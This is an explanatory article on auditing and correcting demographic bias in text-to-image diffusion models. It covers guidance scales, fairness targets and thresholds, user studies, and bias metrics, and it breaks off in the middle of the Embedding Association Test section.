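# Auditing text-to-image models for fairness and steering them with instructions: methods, metrics and limits

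## How does a text-to-image model decide who appears in a picture?

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022 with weights anyone could download, brought these models into wide use. Many of the pictures they produce show people, but prompts seldom describe those people in full. When prompts named only a job, researchers found that the pictures often followed stereotypes, with men filling some occupations almost entirely and women filling others. These findings led to audits, which measure the imbalance, and corrections, which try to change it.

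In an early audit, *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) put more than 150 occupations into the same short sentence (for example, "A photo of the face of a firefighter") and ran each version through Stable Diffusion 1.5. This is a neutral prompt, meaning that it names a person by role or activity without stating gender, race, age or another attribute under audit. A photograph of a face shows a skin tone, an apparent age and usually an apparent gender, so the model has to supply details that the prompt leaves open. Stable Diffusion has no separate step for choosing these details and generates them through the same computation as the helmet and the background.

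### From prompt to picture

Generation begins with the text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to place matching images and texts close together in a shared space. CLIP learned from about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI collected them by searching for roughly 500,000 queries and keeping at most 20,000 pairs for each. The cap balanced the topics but not the people shown within each topic, so all the images kept for a firefighter query could show men.

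Next the system generates a grid of random numbers, the starting noise. This grid is a latent, a compressed stand-in for a picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced working on latents instead of pixels as its main way to reduce computation, and Stable Diffusion uses this approach.

A second network, the denoising network, then receives the noisy latent and the embedding and predicts which part of the latent is noise. The system subtracts some of the predicted noise and repeats the step, often several dozen times. After the last step, a decoder expands the clean latent into a full picture. The denoising network learned to predict noise by training on real pictures with known amounts of noise added, using their captions to help.

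### Classifier-free guidance

Plain denoising follows the prompt only loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, set out. At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the system amplifies the difference between them:

g = ε(xₜ, ∅) + w · (ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, ∅))

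Here xₜ is the noisy latent at step t, c is the embedding of the prompt, ∅ is the empty prompt, ε is the network's noise prediction, w is the guidance scale, and g is the guided prediction that the system subtracts. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the formula returns the prompted prediction. (Ho and Salimans define w as one less than this.) One network can make predictions with and without the prompt because training sometimes withholds the caption; Hugging Face's *stable diffusion* page gives the rate as 10% for several of the version 1 models.

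An example with invented numbers shows how the formula changes a face. Suppose the latent has only two numbers, where a higher first number means more of a helmet and a higher second number means a more masculine face, with zero as the midpoint. The latent is currently (0.50, 0.00). The network predicts noise of (0.20, 0.10) without the prompt and (0.12, 0.08) with it, a difference of (−0.08, −0.02). The word "firefighter" therefore pushes the latent mainly toward a helmet and slightly toward a more masculine face.

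- At w = 1, g is (0.12, 0.08). Subtracting it leaves (0.38, −0.08), a face just on the feminine side.
- At w = 7.5, g is (0.20 − 0.60, 0.10 − 0.15), or (−0.40, −0.05). Subtracting it leaves (0.90, 0.05), a much more definite helmet on a face that has crossed to the masculine side.

Real samplers rescale the terms at each step, some add fresh noise, and no single number in a real latent represents gender. But real samplers do apply the multiplication to everything the prompt changes, including things the user never asked for.

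*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) restates an idealised account of guidance that predicts its effect on a whole set of pictures. The chance of an image is proportional to how common it is without a prompt, multiplied by how well it fits the prompt, with the fit raised to the power w, the guidance scale. Suppose unprompted faces are half women and half men, and a man's face fits "firefighter" twice as well as a woman's. Women then make up one picture in three at w = 1, one in five at w = 2 and one in nine at w = 3. At 7.5, the default for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share falls to about one in 180.

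Actual samplers follow this rule only roughly, and measured shifts are far smaller, though still large enough to matter. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, generated portraits for 33 occupations with FLUX.2, a model from late 2025, at five guidance scales between 1 and 5. For the average occupation, the highest share of women across the five scales was 15.9 percentage points above the lowest. They therefore split the total bias into model bias, which is present at a chosen reference scale, and guidance bias, which is the change as the user moves away from that scale. They also prove that in the idealised case, each group's share stays the same at every scale if the fit to the prompt has the same distribution in every group.

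The empty prompt has a gender bias of its own. In FLUX.2, raising the guidance scale reduced the share of women whenever that share started below about 63%, so even prompts that initially produced a small majority of women tended to shift towards men. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a surplus of women in the empty-prompt prediction, which the formula subtracts. When they shifted the empty prompt towards "male", the threshold moved to 50%, which is good evidence for their explanation.

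### One prompt, many pictures

A text-to-image model generates a different person when the starting noise changes, even if the prompt and all settings stay the same. A prompt therefore corresponds to a distribution of pictures. The attribute share is the fraction of generated images in which a given attribute value appears, such as the fraction showing female-appearing people. Auditors want to know its average over all possible starting noises, which they estimate from a finite batch of images.

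One picture of a male firefighter is almost no evidence of the average share of women among the firefighters a model generates, since a balanced model produces a man half the time. Ten pictures provide more evidence. If the true share of women is 50%, ten men in a row will occur in one of every 1,024 batches on average; if it is 5%, they will occur in about 60% of batches. Friedrich and colleagues generated 250 images per occupation. Skew is a property of a batch, although a single image can be at fault by itself, for example when it contradicts an explicit request or shows a demeaning caricature.

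### Where a skew can enter

The earliest entry point is the collection of images and captions. Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, a public dataset that Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, assembled from web images and their alt-text, the short descriptions that web pages attach to pictures. They used CLIP to score how well each text matched its image and discarded the poor matches. That step removed around 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. CLIP thus helped to choose the training pictures and now also encodes the prompts, so an association inside CLIP has two routes into the output. (LAION (2024), the organisation behind the dataset, has since issued a revised version without known links to suspected child sexual abuse material.)

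Much of the final gender skew can be predicted from the training data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a smaller dataset of the same family and counted how often each gender appeared alongside particular words. A linear fit on those counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models. The other components may contribute to the rest.

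The text encoder is one of the components that influence who appears in a picture. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LightFair*, found the embedding of "CEO" closer to images of men and that of "nurse" closer to images of women. For the six occupations they compared, the gender gap was wider in the finished pictures than in the embeddings. This suggests that the denoising network amplifies the gap, though six occupations is a small sample. Friedrich and colleagues found biases in the data, in CLIP and in the output, but thought it difficult to attribute the discrepancy between the data and the output to any one component. They described it as the result of a complex interplay of the training data, the training objective and the biases of CLIP, which was trained on a different dataset.

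In their survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) also point to the compression of images into latents. They argue that compression keeps what is common in the training images and may lose the finer details of less common skin tones and facial structures.

Generation settings also affect who appears in a picture. Guidance is the best known of these, but the number of denoising steps matters too. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of a lawyer and varied the number of steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% with the same weights and prompt. A published attribute share is therefore incomplete without the settings used.

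The last entry point is a language model that, in some products, rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 works this way. If "a firefighter" becomes "a rugged man in his forties in a soot-stained jacket", the rewrite has set the person's gender and age before denoising starts. Rewriting can also spread descriptions more evenly across demographic groups. Either way, an auditor who sees only the user's prompt and the final picture cannot tell which model was responsible.

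### How newer models differ

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is now several generations old. Its 2023 successor, SDXL, kept the general design but has a denoising network three times larger and a second text encoder (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*). Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models changed more. They replace the UNet, the older type of denoising network, with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. They also use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction in which the latent should move to get from noise to a picture. Judging from the architecture, Smith and colleagues regard the sources of bias as structurally identical in the two designs. Kim and colleagues provide direct support for this in the case of guidance, having observed shifting shares in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 as well as in 1.5.

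Image generators built on language models, such as the one in OpenAI's GPT-4o, can produce a picture as a sequence of small pieces, drawing each at random from predicted probabilities, much as a chatbot produces words. Chance then enters at every draw instead of through one grid of starting noise. A neutral prompt still leaves the same details open, and the outputs still form a distribution, so auditors can still count who appears. Corrections that edit CLIP's embeddings or intervene in denoising have no direct counterpart in these generators.

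### Who appears, and how

Demographic skew is about who appears in the pictures, while a stereotype, in the narrower sense useful for auditing, is about which clothes, tools, settings or moods accompany each group. Suppose a model returns 100 firefighters, 50 women and 50 men. If the men hold hoses in front of burning buildings while the women smile in clean uniforms beside a parked engine, the pictures are stereotyped even though the gender split is even. If the model instead returns 95 men and 5 women, all in the same gear and doing the same work, there is a severe skew but no difference in how the women are shown.

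The skew concerns the probability of each group given the prompt, while the stereotype concerns the probability of each visual detail given both the prompt and the group. Correcting the skew can leave the stereotype unchanged or make it worse. Smith and colleagues make a similar distinction between representation bias and stereotyping bias, although their second category also covers links between groups and roles. This overlap is hard to avoid, because a shortage of women among firefighters is a skew within one prompt, but together with a shortage of men among nurses it forms a stereotype about work.

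### Audits, corrections and held-out prompts

To audit a text-to-image model, auditors generate many images under stated prompts and settings, label the people in them, and compare the share of each attribute with a reference. The labels usually come from an attribute classifier, a separate model that estimates apparent gender, race or age. Rahman and colleagues add a tolerance around the reference, so an audit can find that the model meets the criterion, that it violates it, or that the evidence is inconclusive.

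A correction is any change meant to bring the shares closer to the reference. It may add words to the prompt, or alter embeddings, internal features or weights. It may also steer the denoising, as Friedrich and colleagues' Fair Diffusion method does by adding a term to the guidance formula.

Testing a correction on held-out prompts, which were not used to develop, tune or first audit it, shows whether it has changed the model's behaviour in general or only its output for the prompts already used. Kim and colleagues ran a modest test of this kind on Stable Diffusion 3. Their correction, StayFair, shifts the empty prompt by an amount that depends on the prompt in use. When they tuned that amount on the prompt under test, the swing in the share of women across guidance scales fell from 9.9 to 7.8 percentage points. When they took the amount from a table that had no entry for that combination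 of occupation and wording, the swing fell only to 8.6. The table could still include the same occupation in other wordings, so a new occupation would have been a harder test.

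## What would count as a fair set of images?

An auditor who counts two women among 100 pictures of software developers has measured a skew. To call the result unfair, the auditor also needs a target for the count. Smith and colleagues found three main kinds of target in the research literature: equal shares for every group, shares that match a real population, and equal performance for every group.

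Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, used SDXL to generate 100 portraits for each of 12 occupations. Amazon's labelling software identified two of the software developers as women and 92 as men. Women make up 20.3% of software developers in the US workforce, according to official figures cited in the paper. The share of women in the model's portraits is therefore 48 percentage points below an equal split and 18 points below their share of the workforce.

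### Equal shares

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, call equal representation perhaps the most intuitive target. The prompt "a software developer" doesn't specify a gender, so a model that draws women and men equally often adds no skew of its own. Equal shares also work where no statistics exist, as with "an attractive person" and "a civilized person", two prompts in *INFELM*, a fairness test from TikTok (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Friedrich and colleagues add that pictures of women in male-dominated jobs, and of men in female-dominated ones, may encourage young people to follow their interests.

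The main objection is that an equal split does not match the actual makeup of most occupations. Someone illustrating an article about the shortage of women in software would get pictures showing as many women as men.

### Shares that match a population

Matching the workforce avoids that problem. If people take generated pictures as information about the world, a set with 20 women in 100 gives them roughly the right impression. Auditors can also use published figures to check whether a model meets this target, and current models often miss it. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US workforce figures.

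An auditor who tests whether images match real gender proportions has to decide which population to use. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, review audits that used US labour statistics, Australian data on pharmacists, and figures from American and European societies of anaesthetists. A model with users in many countries cannot match all of their workforces. Matching also carries past exclusion forward, since if women were kept out of an occupation for decades, the images will go on showing it as male. Many users also see only a few pictures at a time. If each picture has a 20.3% chance of showing a woman, about 40% of four-picture batches will show none.

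### Equal quality and prompt accuracy

The performance target is that a model should work equally well for each group. The prompts "a female software developer" and "a male software developer" should produce equally good pictures, each showing the person the user asked for. One advantage of this target is that nobody needs to decide who should appear by default. Failures are also hard to dispute, because the user made a clear request and the model got it wrong.

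Jin and colleagues measured how often the apparent gender or skin tone in a picture contradicted the prompt. The average across nine models was 2.9% for gender and 66.8% for skin tone. The method may account for some of the skin tone figure, since prompts such as "an Asian firefighter" name a group that has no single skin tone. Both figures are overall error rates, but a test of parity would have to compare the rates between groups.

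A model can meet this target even if it draws only men for the neutral prompt, as long as it draws women well on request. Conversely, a model might show 50 women and 50 men but distort the women's faces more often, or draw one group with less variety. AlDahoul and colleagues generated 1,000 SDXL faces for each of six racial groups and compared the faces within each group by cosine similarity, which is higher when two embeddings are more alike. White faces varied most and Middle Eastern faces least, so even with equal numbers of each, viewers would still have seen less variety among Middle Eastern people.

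For software developers, then, no single count can satisfy both of the first two targets, and neither 50 women nor 20 guarantees the third.

### What Definition 1 requires

Friedrich and colleagues give their target a formal statement, Definition 1, under the name of fairness or statistical parity:

P(x, y = 1 | a = 1) = P(x, y = 1 | a = 0)

Here x is an image, y = 1 means that the image has a particular label, such as "firefighter", and a is the protected attribute, with a = 1 for women and a = 0 for men. The equation then means that a picture of a woman is as likely to show a firefighter as a picture of a man is. It compares firefighters as a fraction of all the women with firefighters as a fraction of all the men, so it does not require an equal split among firefighters.

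Bayes' rule connects the two readings. Writing F for "the image shows a firefighter", it gives

P(F | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | F) · P(F) / P(a = 1)

P(F | a = 0) = P(a = 0 | F) · P(F) / P(a = 0)

Definition 1 makes the left-hand sides equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and cancelling P(F) leaves

P(a = 1 | F) / P(a = 0 | F) = P(a = 1) / P(a = 0)

The ratio of women to men among the firefighters must therefore equal the ratio in the whole image set. It is one to one only if that set has equal numbers of women and men.

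Suppose a set has 300 pictures of women and 700 of men, and 100 of the 1,000 pictures show firefighters. Definition 1 holds if 30 of the firefighters are women and 70 are men, because 10% of each group are then firefighters. An equal split violates it, because 16.7% of the women would be firefighters but only 7.1% of the men.

Taken literally, the definition has odd results. A model that drew 10% women in every occupation would pass, since knowing a person's gender would not help predict their job. Whether the images of firefighters pass would also depend on which other occupations the audit included. Adding pictures of nurses, most of them women, would raise the overall share of women, and so the share required among firefighters.

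In their experiments, Friedrich and colleagues use a simpler test. They assume that equal numbers of female- and male-appearing people are desirable in each occupation, "as derived from Def. 1". This follows from the definition only if the two groups are also equally common overall. The test is stricter than the definition, because a set with an equal split in every occupation is also balanced overall and so satisfies Definition 1, but a set can satisfy Definition 1 without an equal split in every occupation. Jin and colleagues similarly start from equal acceptance rates and then measure the distance from equal shares.

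### From a target to a pass mark

An auditor who has only a target cannot judge whether 45% women is close enough to 50%. Smith and colleagues separate target fairness, where researchers state an ideal and measure the distance to it, from threshold fairness, where researchers also fix how much deviation they will accept. They consider a target enough for exploring a model or comparing several. But they think anyone who certifies a model, approves it for release or announces that a correction has made it fair should set a threshold in advance and allow for measurement error. Otherwise, a developer can claim that any reduction in the gap has made the model fair.

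Friedrich and colleagues treat a share of women between 46% and 54% as fair. With 250 images per occupation, chance alone will put some occupations outside this band even if the model is equally likely to generate women and men for them. Smith and colleagues describe this work inconsistently, saying in one place that it stops short of an acceptance band and in another that it is an example of threshold fairness. Friedrich and colleagues do set a band, but they apply it to medians as well as to single occupations, and a median can fall inside the band while many occupations fall outside it.

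Jin and colleagues take their threshold from the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use as a rough check for discrimination in hiring. Under that rule, a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. In the version for images, a group g passes if

|n_g / N − p_g| ≤ 0.2 · p_g

where n_g is the number of pictures showing the group, N is the total and p_g is the target share. For two groups with equal targets, anything from 40% to 60% passes. This is looser than the rule it adapts, because 40 is only two-thirds of 60. A true four-fifths ratio would require the smaller group to make up at least 44.4%.

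The same set of images can be judged fair or unfair depending on the target and threshold, as in the example of software developers. The last column applies the formula from Jin and colleagues to the workforce share of 20.3%, which gives a range of about 16% to 24%.

| Women among software developers | Equal shares, ±4 points | Equal shares, four-fifths formula | Workforce share, four-fifths formula |
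|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 20% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 42% | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 50% | Pass | Pass | Fail |

With more than two groups, the result also depends on how an auditor combines the deviations. Jin and colleagues compute an overall bias score by adding up the deviations of all groups and dividing by the largest total possible, and they count a score below 0.2 as fair. If the target is 20% for each of five skin-tone groups and a model produces 35%, 5%, 20%, 20% and 20%, the overall score is 0.19, which passes. But the second group appears at a quarter of its target rate and clearly fails the formula for single groups. None of the nine models they tested passed even the overall test. DALL·E 3 came closest with a gender score of 0.36, which for a single prompt would mean a split of 68 to 32.

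### Who should choose the target?

Smith and colleagues complain that researchers tend to aim for either an equal split or a match with workforce statistics but rarely defend the choice, though both targets rest on value judgements. They point out that an equal target ignores how common each group is in reality, and that a developer can reach 50/50 while serving one group worse. They want researchers to explain why they chose a target and what they give up by choosing it.

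Friedrich and colleagues reply that a controllable system does not need one target for everybody. A user of Fair Diffusion can ask for a 70/30 split, or for the proportions in a country's workforce. An institution could over-represent a group for a time to draw attention to that group's exclusion, or shift the shares gradually so that the public gets used to the change. "We do not argue for any specific proportion," they write. AlDahoul and colleagues' correction also accepts any distribution of race and gender, although they tested it with equal shares.

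This reply is convincing for a publisher that knows its audience and purpose. It is weaker for a general product, because many people will never open the settings and the company's default becomes their target. Friedrich and colleagues also acknowledge that a malicious user could instruct the system to amplify a bias, and the people who later see the pictures have no say in the setting. Companies therefore still need to justify their defaults, and researchers have looked for a justification in how generated pictures affect viewers and in what users say they want.

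### Do generated pictures change what viewers believe?

AlDahoul and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments in which US participants each looked at six pictures and then estimated a real-world percentage. In the first, participants saw chefs, dietitians or journalists and estimated what percentage of them in the United States are White. Some saw six White people, and others saw one person from each of six racial groups. In the second, participants saw either six men or three men and three women, and estimated the percentage of men among accountants, mathematicians or tailors. In the other two, they estimated the percentage of Middle Eastern men who have beards and of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

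Participants who saw the varied pictures gave lower estimates than those people did on all four questions. The uniform pictures raised the estimates on every question except the share of White workers. Attributing the pictures to AI rather than to an artist made no significant difference.

This is good evidence that generated pictures can shift beliefs, at least for the few minutes between seeing them and answering. It is weaker evidence that pictures should show groups in equal shares. AlDahoul and colleagues treat a lower estimate as a less biased one, but each question has a true answer, and seeing six chefs of whom one is White would lower a viewer's estimate of the White share whether it started too high or too low. If viewers learn proportions from pictures, that is also a reason to show them the real proportions.

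Sim and colleagues tested whether generated images affect a less conscious association, the one between men and brilliance. Across three studies, 1,881 participants used what they believed was a prototype image generator. Most of them saw pictures of people at work in which the researchers controlled the gender ratio. Participants then took an implicit association test, which uses sorting speed to estimate how strongly a person links men with brilliance. In the first study, only pictures that reversed the stereotype in every occupation had an effect, lowering the average score from 0.20 to 0.10. Stereotypical pictures did not strengthen the link, nor did balanced pictures weaken it. The second study replicated this reduction against one comparison group but not the other, and the third found no effect. Stated beliefs about gender and brilliance did not change in either of the two studies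 that measured them. These results suggest that brief use of a balanced generator has little effect on automatic associations.

Pictures may matter more through the choices they give people. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults. Participants made fewer biased choices when the available pictures included fewer stereotypes. Being aware of the problem was not enough to stop people from picking pictures with stereotypes that seemed harmless.

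### What do users want?

Richter and colleagues asked 719 Americans to estimate the gender balance of several groups, including firefighters, nurses and thieves, and hid these questions among others about unrelated statistics. Each participant then saw 11 generated images of ten people from one group, with the number of women ranging from zero to ten, and indicated which balance was appropriate. Only 5% chose an equal split. Another 26% chose exactly the balance they had estimated, and about a third chose one that differed from their estimate by one person in ten, perhaps partly because they had forgotten their earlier answer. About 12% wanted the less common gender to be in the majority, and 14% wanted only the more common gender.

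These participants were matching their own beliefs about reality, which can differ from the statistics, and they sometimes departed from those beliefs. For chief executives, the share of men they found appropriate was 14 points below the share they believed to be real.

Equal shares got much more support when Sim and colleagues asked 525 people to choose a general policy for image generators. The largest group, 44%, still wanted images to reflect society accurately, but 32.4% chose equal numbers and 18.3% said it did not matter. Just 4% wanted pictures that run against the stereotype, the only kind that had lowered implicit bias in the earlier studies. The answers also depended on what people had just seen. Women who had viewed balanced or counter-stereotypical pictures most often chose equality, while women who had viewed only objects most often chose accuracy. Men preferred accuracy in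 every condition.

The difference in wording probably explains part of the gap between 5% and 32.4%. People may endorse equality as a principle and still find a picture of five male and five female firefighters wrong.

*Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar tension in interviews with 17 people in the United States. Participants compared pictures from ordinary prompts with pictures from prompts that a language model had rewritten to reduce stereotypes. In 153 comparisons, they preferred the rewritten version 47.06% of the time, the original 43.14% of the time, and neither in the rest. Many said they wanted diversity but found the stereotypical pictures closer to what they had imagined. One expected a Bangladeshi person to have a beard and dark skin, yet was disappointed to see no men among the pictures of "a beautiful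 person". The result is weak evidence about demographic shares in particular, because the sample was small and the rewriting also changed settings, clothes and the number of people in the picture.

All three studies recruited in the United States, and Richter and colleagues caution that preferences cannot settle what is ethical. Their recommendation is that designers who depart from users' expectations should say so and give their reasons. (For prompts about a specific historical group, the record can settle the question.)

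### The categories behind the shares

Measuring shares requires a list of groups, and the list for gender usually contains only women and men. A target of half each therefore gives non-binary people a share of zero. Adding a third category would not easily fix this. Three equal shares would be far from the makeup of any population, and a person's appearance in a picture need not reveal their gender. A model could signal "non-binary" only by giving people a recognisable look, which would create a new stereotype. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that their binary labels are inadequate, and found that instructions to produce non-binary people gave fragile results. Prompt accuracy is a more workable target, meaning that a model asked for a non-binary engineer should produce a varied set of credible engineers.

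If a fair set of images has equal shares for each racial group, the target depends on how the groups are defined. AlDahoul and colleagues used FairFace, a dataset of faces with seven racial labels, and merged "East Asian" and "Southeast Asian" into one. Equal shares over the original seven labels would give these two groups 28.6% of the images between them, while equal shares over the merged list of six would give them 16.7%, and neither split is more equal than the other.

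Jin and colleagues used US census categories, plus South Asian, only to diversify their classifier's training faces. They note that these categories reflect a social rather than biological definition of race in the United States. In their audit, they instead count skin tones in five bands from light to dark. This avoids assigning anyone a race, but AlDahoul and colleagues object that skin tone cannot distinguish an Asian person from an equally light-skinned White person. A model's images could therefore have a perfect spread of skin tones and still leave out whole populations.

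A set of images can also meet separate targets for gender and skin tone but leave out some combinations of the two. If 100 pictures of software developers show 50 light-skinned women and 50 dark-skinned men, both categories are evenly split, but there are no dark-skinned women or light-skinned men. To rule this out, an auditor has to set targets for combinations, and their number grows quickly. Six racial groups and two genders make 12 combinations, and adding four age bands raises that to 48.

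## How is bias in generated images measured?

After choosing groups and a target, auditors choose prompts, label the generated images and turn the labels into a score they can compare with the target.

### Running an audit

Friedrich and colleagues put every occupation into the same sentence, so differences between firefighters and teachers could not come from the surrounding words. But the sentence did not suit every occupation. "A photo of the face of a dishwasher" mostly produced pictures of the kitchen appliance. Jin and colleagues covered more subjects, with 246 prompts on six themes, including occupation, wealth, education, crime and beauty. They developed the prompts with experts from a working group at the Aspen Institute.

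Auditors then generate many images per prompt with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number the software uses to produce the starting noise. Friedrich and colleagues generated more than 37,000 images from one model. Jin and colleagues generated 100 per prompt from each of nine models, about 221,000 in total. To test a correction, auditors can also reuse seeds. Friedrich and colleagues generated each picture with and without their correction, using the same seed and settings, so only the correction differed.

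Next, an attribute classifier labels each picture. Classifiers make mistakes, and some pictures contain nobody to label. If 50 of the 250 pictures for "dishwasher" show a person and the other 200 show machines, a result of 60% women describes only those 50 pictures. An audit should therefore state how many pictures it left out.

Auditors usually finish by comparing the generated images with equal shares or workforce figures, but they can also use the training data as a reference. Friedrich and colleagues searched LAION-5B for images that CLIP matched to their prompts, and found about 1.8 million across all the occupations. They labelled these with the same classifier as the generated images. They counted it as bias amplification when the generated images for an occupation were over four percentage points more skewed than the training images. They acknowledge that CLIP's own biases may have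 affected which training images the search returned.

### From counts to a score

Suppose an auditor generates 100 pictures for each of four occupations, labels each person as a woman or a man, and sets a target of equal shares. The counts below are invented.

| Occupation | Women | Men | Total variation | L2 distance | KL divergence (bits) | 1 − normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
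| Firefighter | 10 | 90 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Chef | 30 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Librarian | 70 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Nurse | 90 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| All four together | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest score is the attribute share, q_g = n_g / N, where n_g is the number of pictures showing group g and N is the total number of pictures. The share of women among the firefighters is 10/100, or 0.10. The attribute share is the only one of the five scores that gives the direction of the skew, since the other four are the same for firefighters and nurses.

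Total variation adds up the gaps between each share and its target p_g, then halves the sum:

TV = ½ Σ_g |q_g − p_g|

For the firefighters this is ½ (0.40 + 0.40) = 0.40, which means that 40 of the 100 pictures would have to show someone of the other gender for the set to reach the target. Jin and colleagues use a rescaled version of this distance as their overall bias score, which would be 0.80 for the firefighters.

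The L2 distance squares the gaps before adding them:

L2 = √( Σ_g (q_g − p_g)² )

With two groups, L2 distance is total variation multiplied by √2, so it adds no information. With more groups, it gives extra weight to large gaps. For example, suppose the target is 20% for each of five skin-tone bands. If one band is 20 points too high and another is 20 points too low, total variation is 0.20 and L2 is 0.28. If two bands are 10 points too high and two are 10 points too low, total variation is still 0.20, but L2 falls to 0.20.

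KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, uses ratios instead of differences:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_g q_g log₂(q_g / p_g)

For the firefighters, KL(q‖p) is 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.50) + 0.90 × log₂(0.90/0.50), or 0.53 bits. It measures how much evidence the average picture provides that the model is not following the target. It rises faster than the other distances as a skew becomes extreme. The firefighters' total variation is twice the chefs', but their KL divergence is more than four times as high. The order of q and p matters. If a model never draws a woman, KL(q‖p) is 1 bit, while KL(p‖q) is infinite.

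*OpenBias* (2024), a method for finding biases without a fixed list, uses one minus normalised entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the pictures are spread over K groups, and dividing it by its maximum, log₂ K, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 1 − H(q) / log₂ K, where H(q) = −Σ_g q_g log₂ q_g

The entropy score is 0 when all groups are equally common and 1 when every picture shows the same group. If every target share is 1/K, the KL divergence simplifies to log₂ K − H(q), and dividing that by log₂ K gives the entropy score. With two groups, log₂ K is 1, so the two scores are identical, which is why the last two columns of the table agree.

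The entropy score therefore always uses equal shares as the target. If the auditor changed the target for firefighters to 20% women, total variation would fall from 0.40 to 0.10 and KL divergence from 0.53 to 0.05. The entropy score would stay at 0.53, because its formula doesn't let the auditor set a different target.

### How averages hide opposite skews

The four invented occupations have 200 women and 200 men in total, and every distance is zero. A model that drew 50 women and 50 men for each occupation would get the same result.

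Friedrich and colleagues also found that in real images, the average share of women across all occupations fell inside the fair boundary, even though many occupations were strongly skewed toward women or men. They therefore split the occupations into two groups by whether women made up more than half of the people in the matching training images, and reported a median for each group. There were 64 occupations in the female-biased group and 86 in the male-biased group.

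Group medians prevent most of the cancellation but not all of it, because an occupation's generated images can be skewed in the opposite direction from its training images, as happened with "aide". Such an occupation stays in its original group and pulls that group's median towards balance, or past it.

Auditors can avoid the problem by computing a distance for each occupation before averaging. In the invented table, the mean total variation is (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.30. This mean does not show the direction of any skew, so the shares for each occupation are still worth publishing.

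Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, warn that averaging over prompts can mask biases, but they also compare models using averages over 11 occupations. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an average similarity of 0.56 to pictures of men in the same occupations and 0.44 to pictures of women. For version 2.1 the figures were 0.52 and 0.48, which they interpret as lower gender bias. The averages alone cannot establish this, since a stronger skew towards women among librarians would also have brought the two averages closer together. Their results for single occupations are better evidence, showing that the skew shrank for accountants and pharmacists.

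A balanced gender ratio within one occupation can also hide skews. When Chinchure and colleagues added a continent to the prompt for a pharmacist, the ratio of men to women rose for Asia and Africa and fell for Europe.

### The image Embedding Association Test

Auditors can also look for bias in embeddings, before a model has generated anything. They usually use the image Embedding Association Test, which Steed and Caliskan (2020) introduced in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*. It is modelled on the implicit association test, the timed sorting task that Sim and colleagues gave their participants. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, had replaced sorting speed with the similarity between word embeddings, and Steed and Caliskan applied the same formulas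 to image embeddings.

The test needs four sets of pictures. Two show the groups under study, such as men (X) and women (Y), and two show the ideas that might be linked to them, such as science (A) and the arts (B). Each picture w of a person gets an association score, which is its average cosine similarity to the science pictures minus its average cosine similarity to the arts pictures:

s(w, A, B) = mean_{a∈A} cos(w, a) − mean_{b∈B} cos(w, b)

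Here is an invented example with three men and three women.

| Picture | Similarity to science | Similarity to arts | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Man 2 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Man 3 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Woman 1 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Woman 2 | 0.23 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Woman 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The test statistic is the sum of the men's scores minus the sum of the women's:

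s(X, Y, A, B) = Σ_{x∈X} s(x, A, B) − Σ_{y∈Y} s(y, A, B)

In the example, this is 0.15 − (−0.03) = 0.18. A positive number means the pictures of men are closer to science, relative to the arts, than the pictures of women are.

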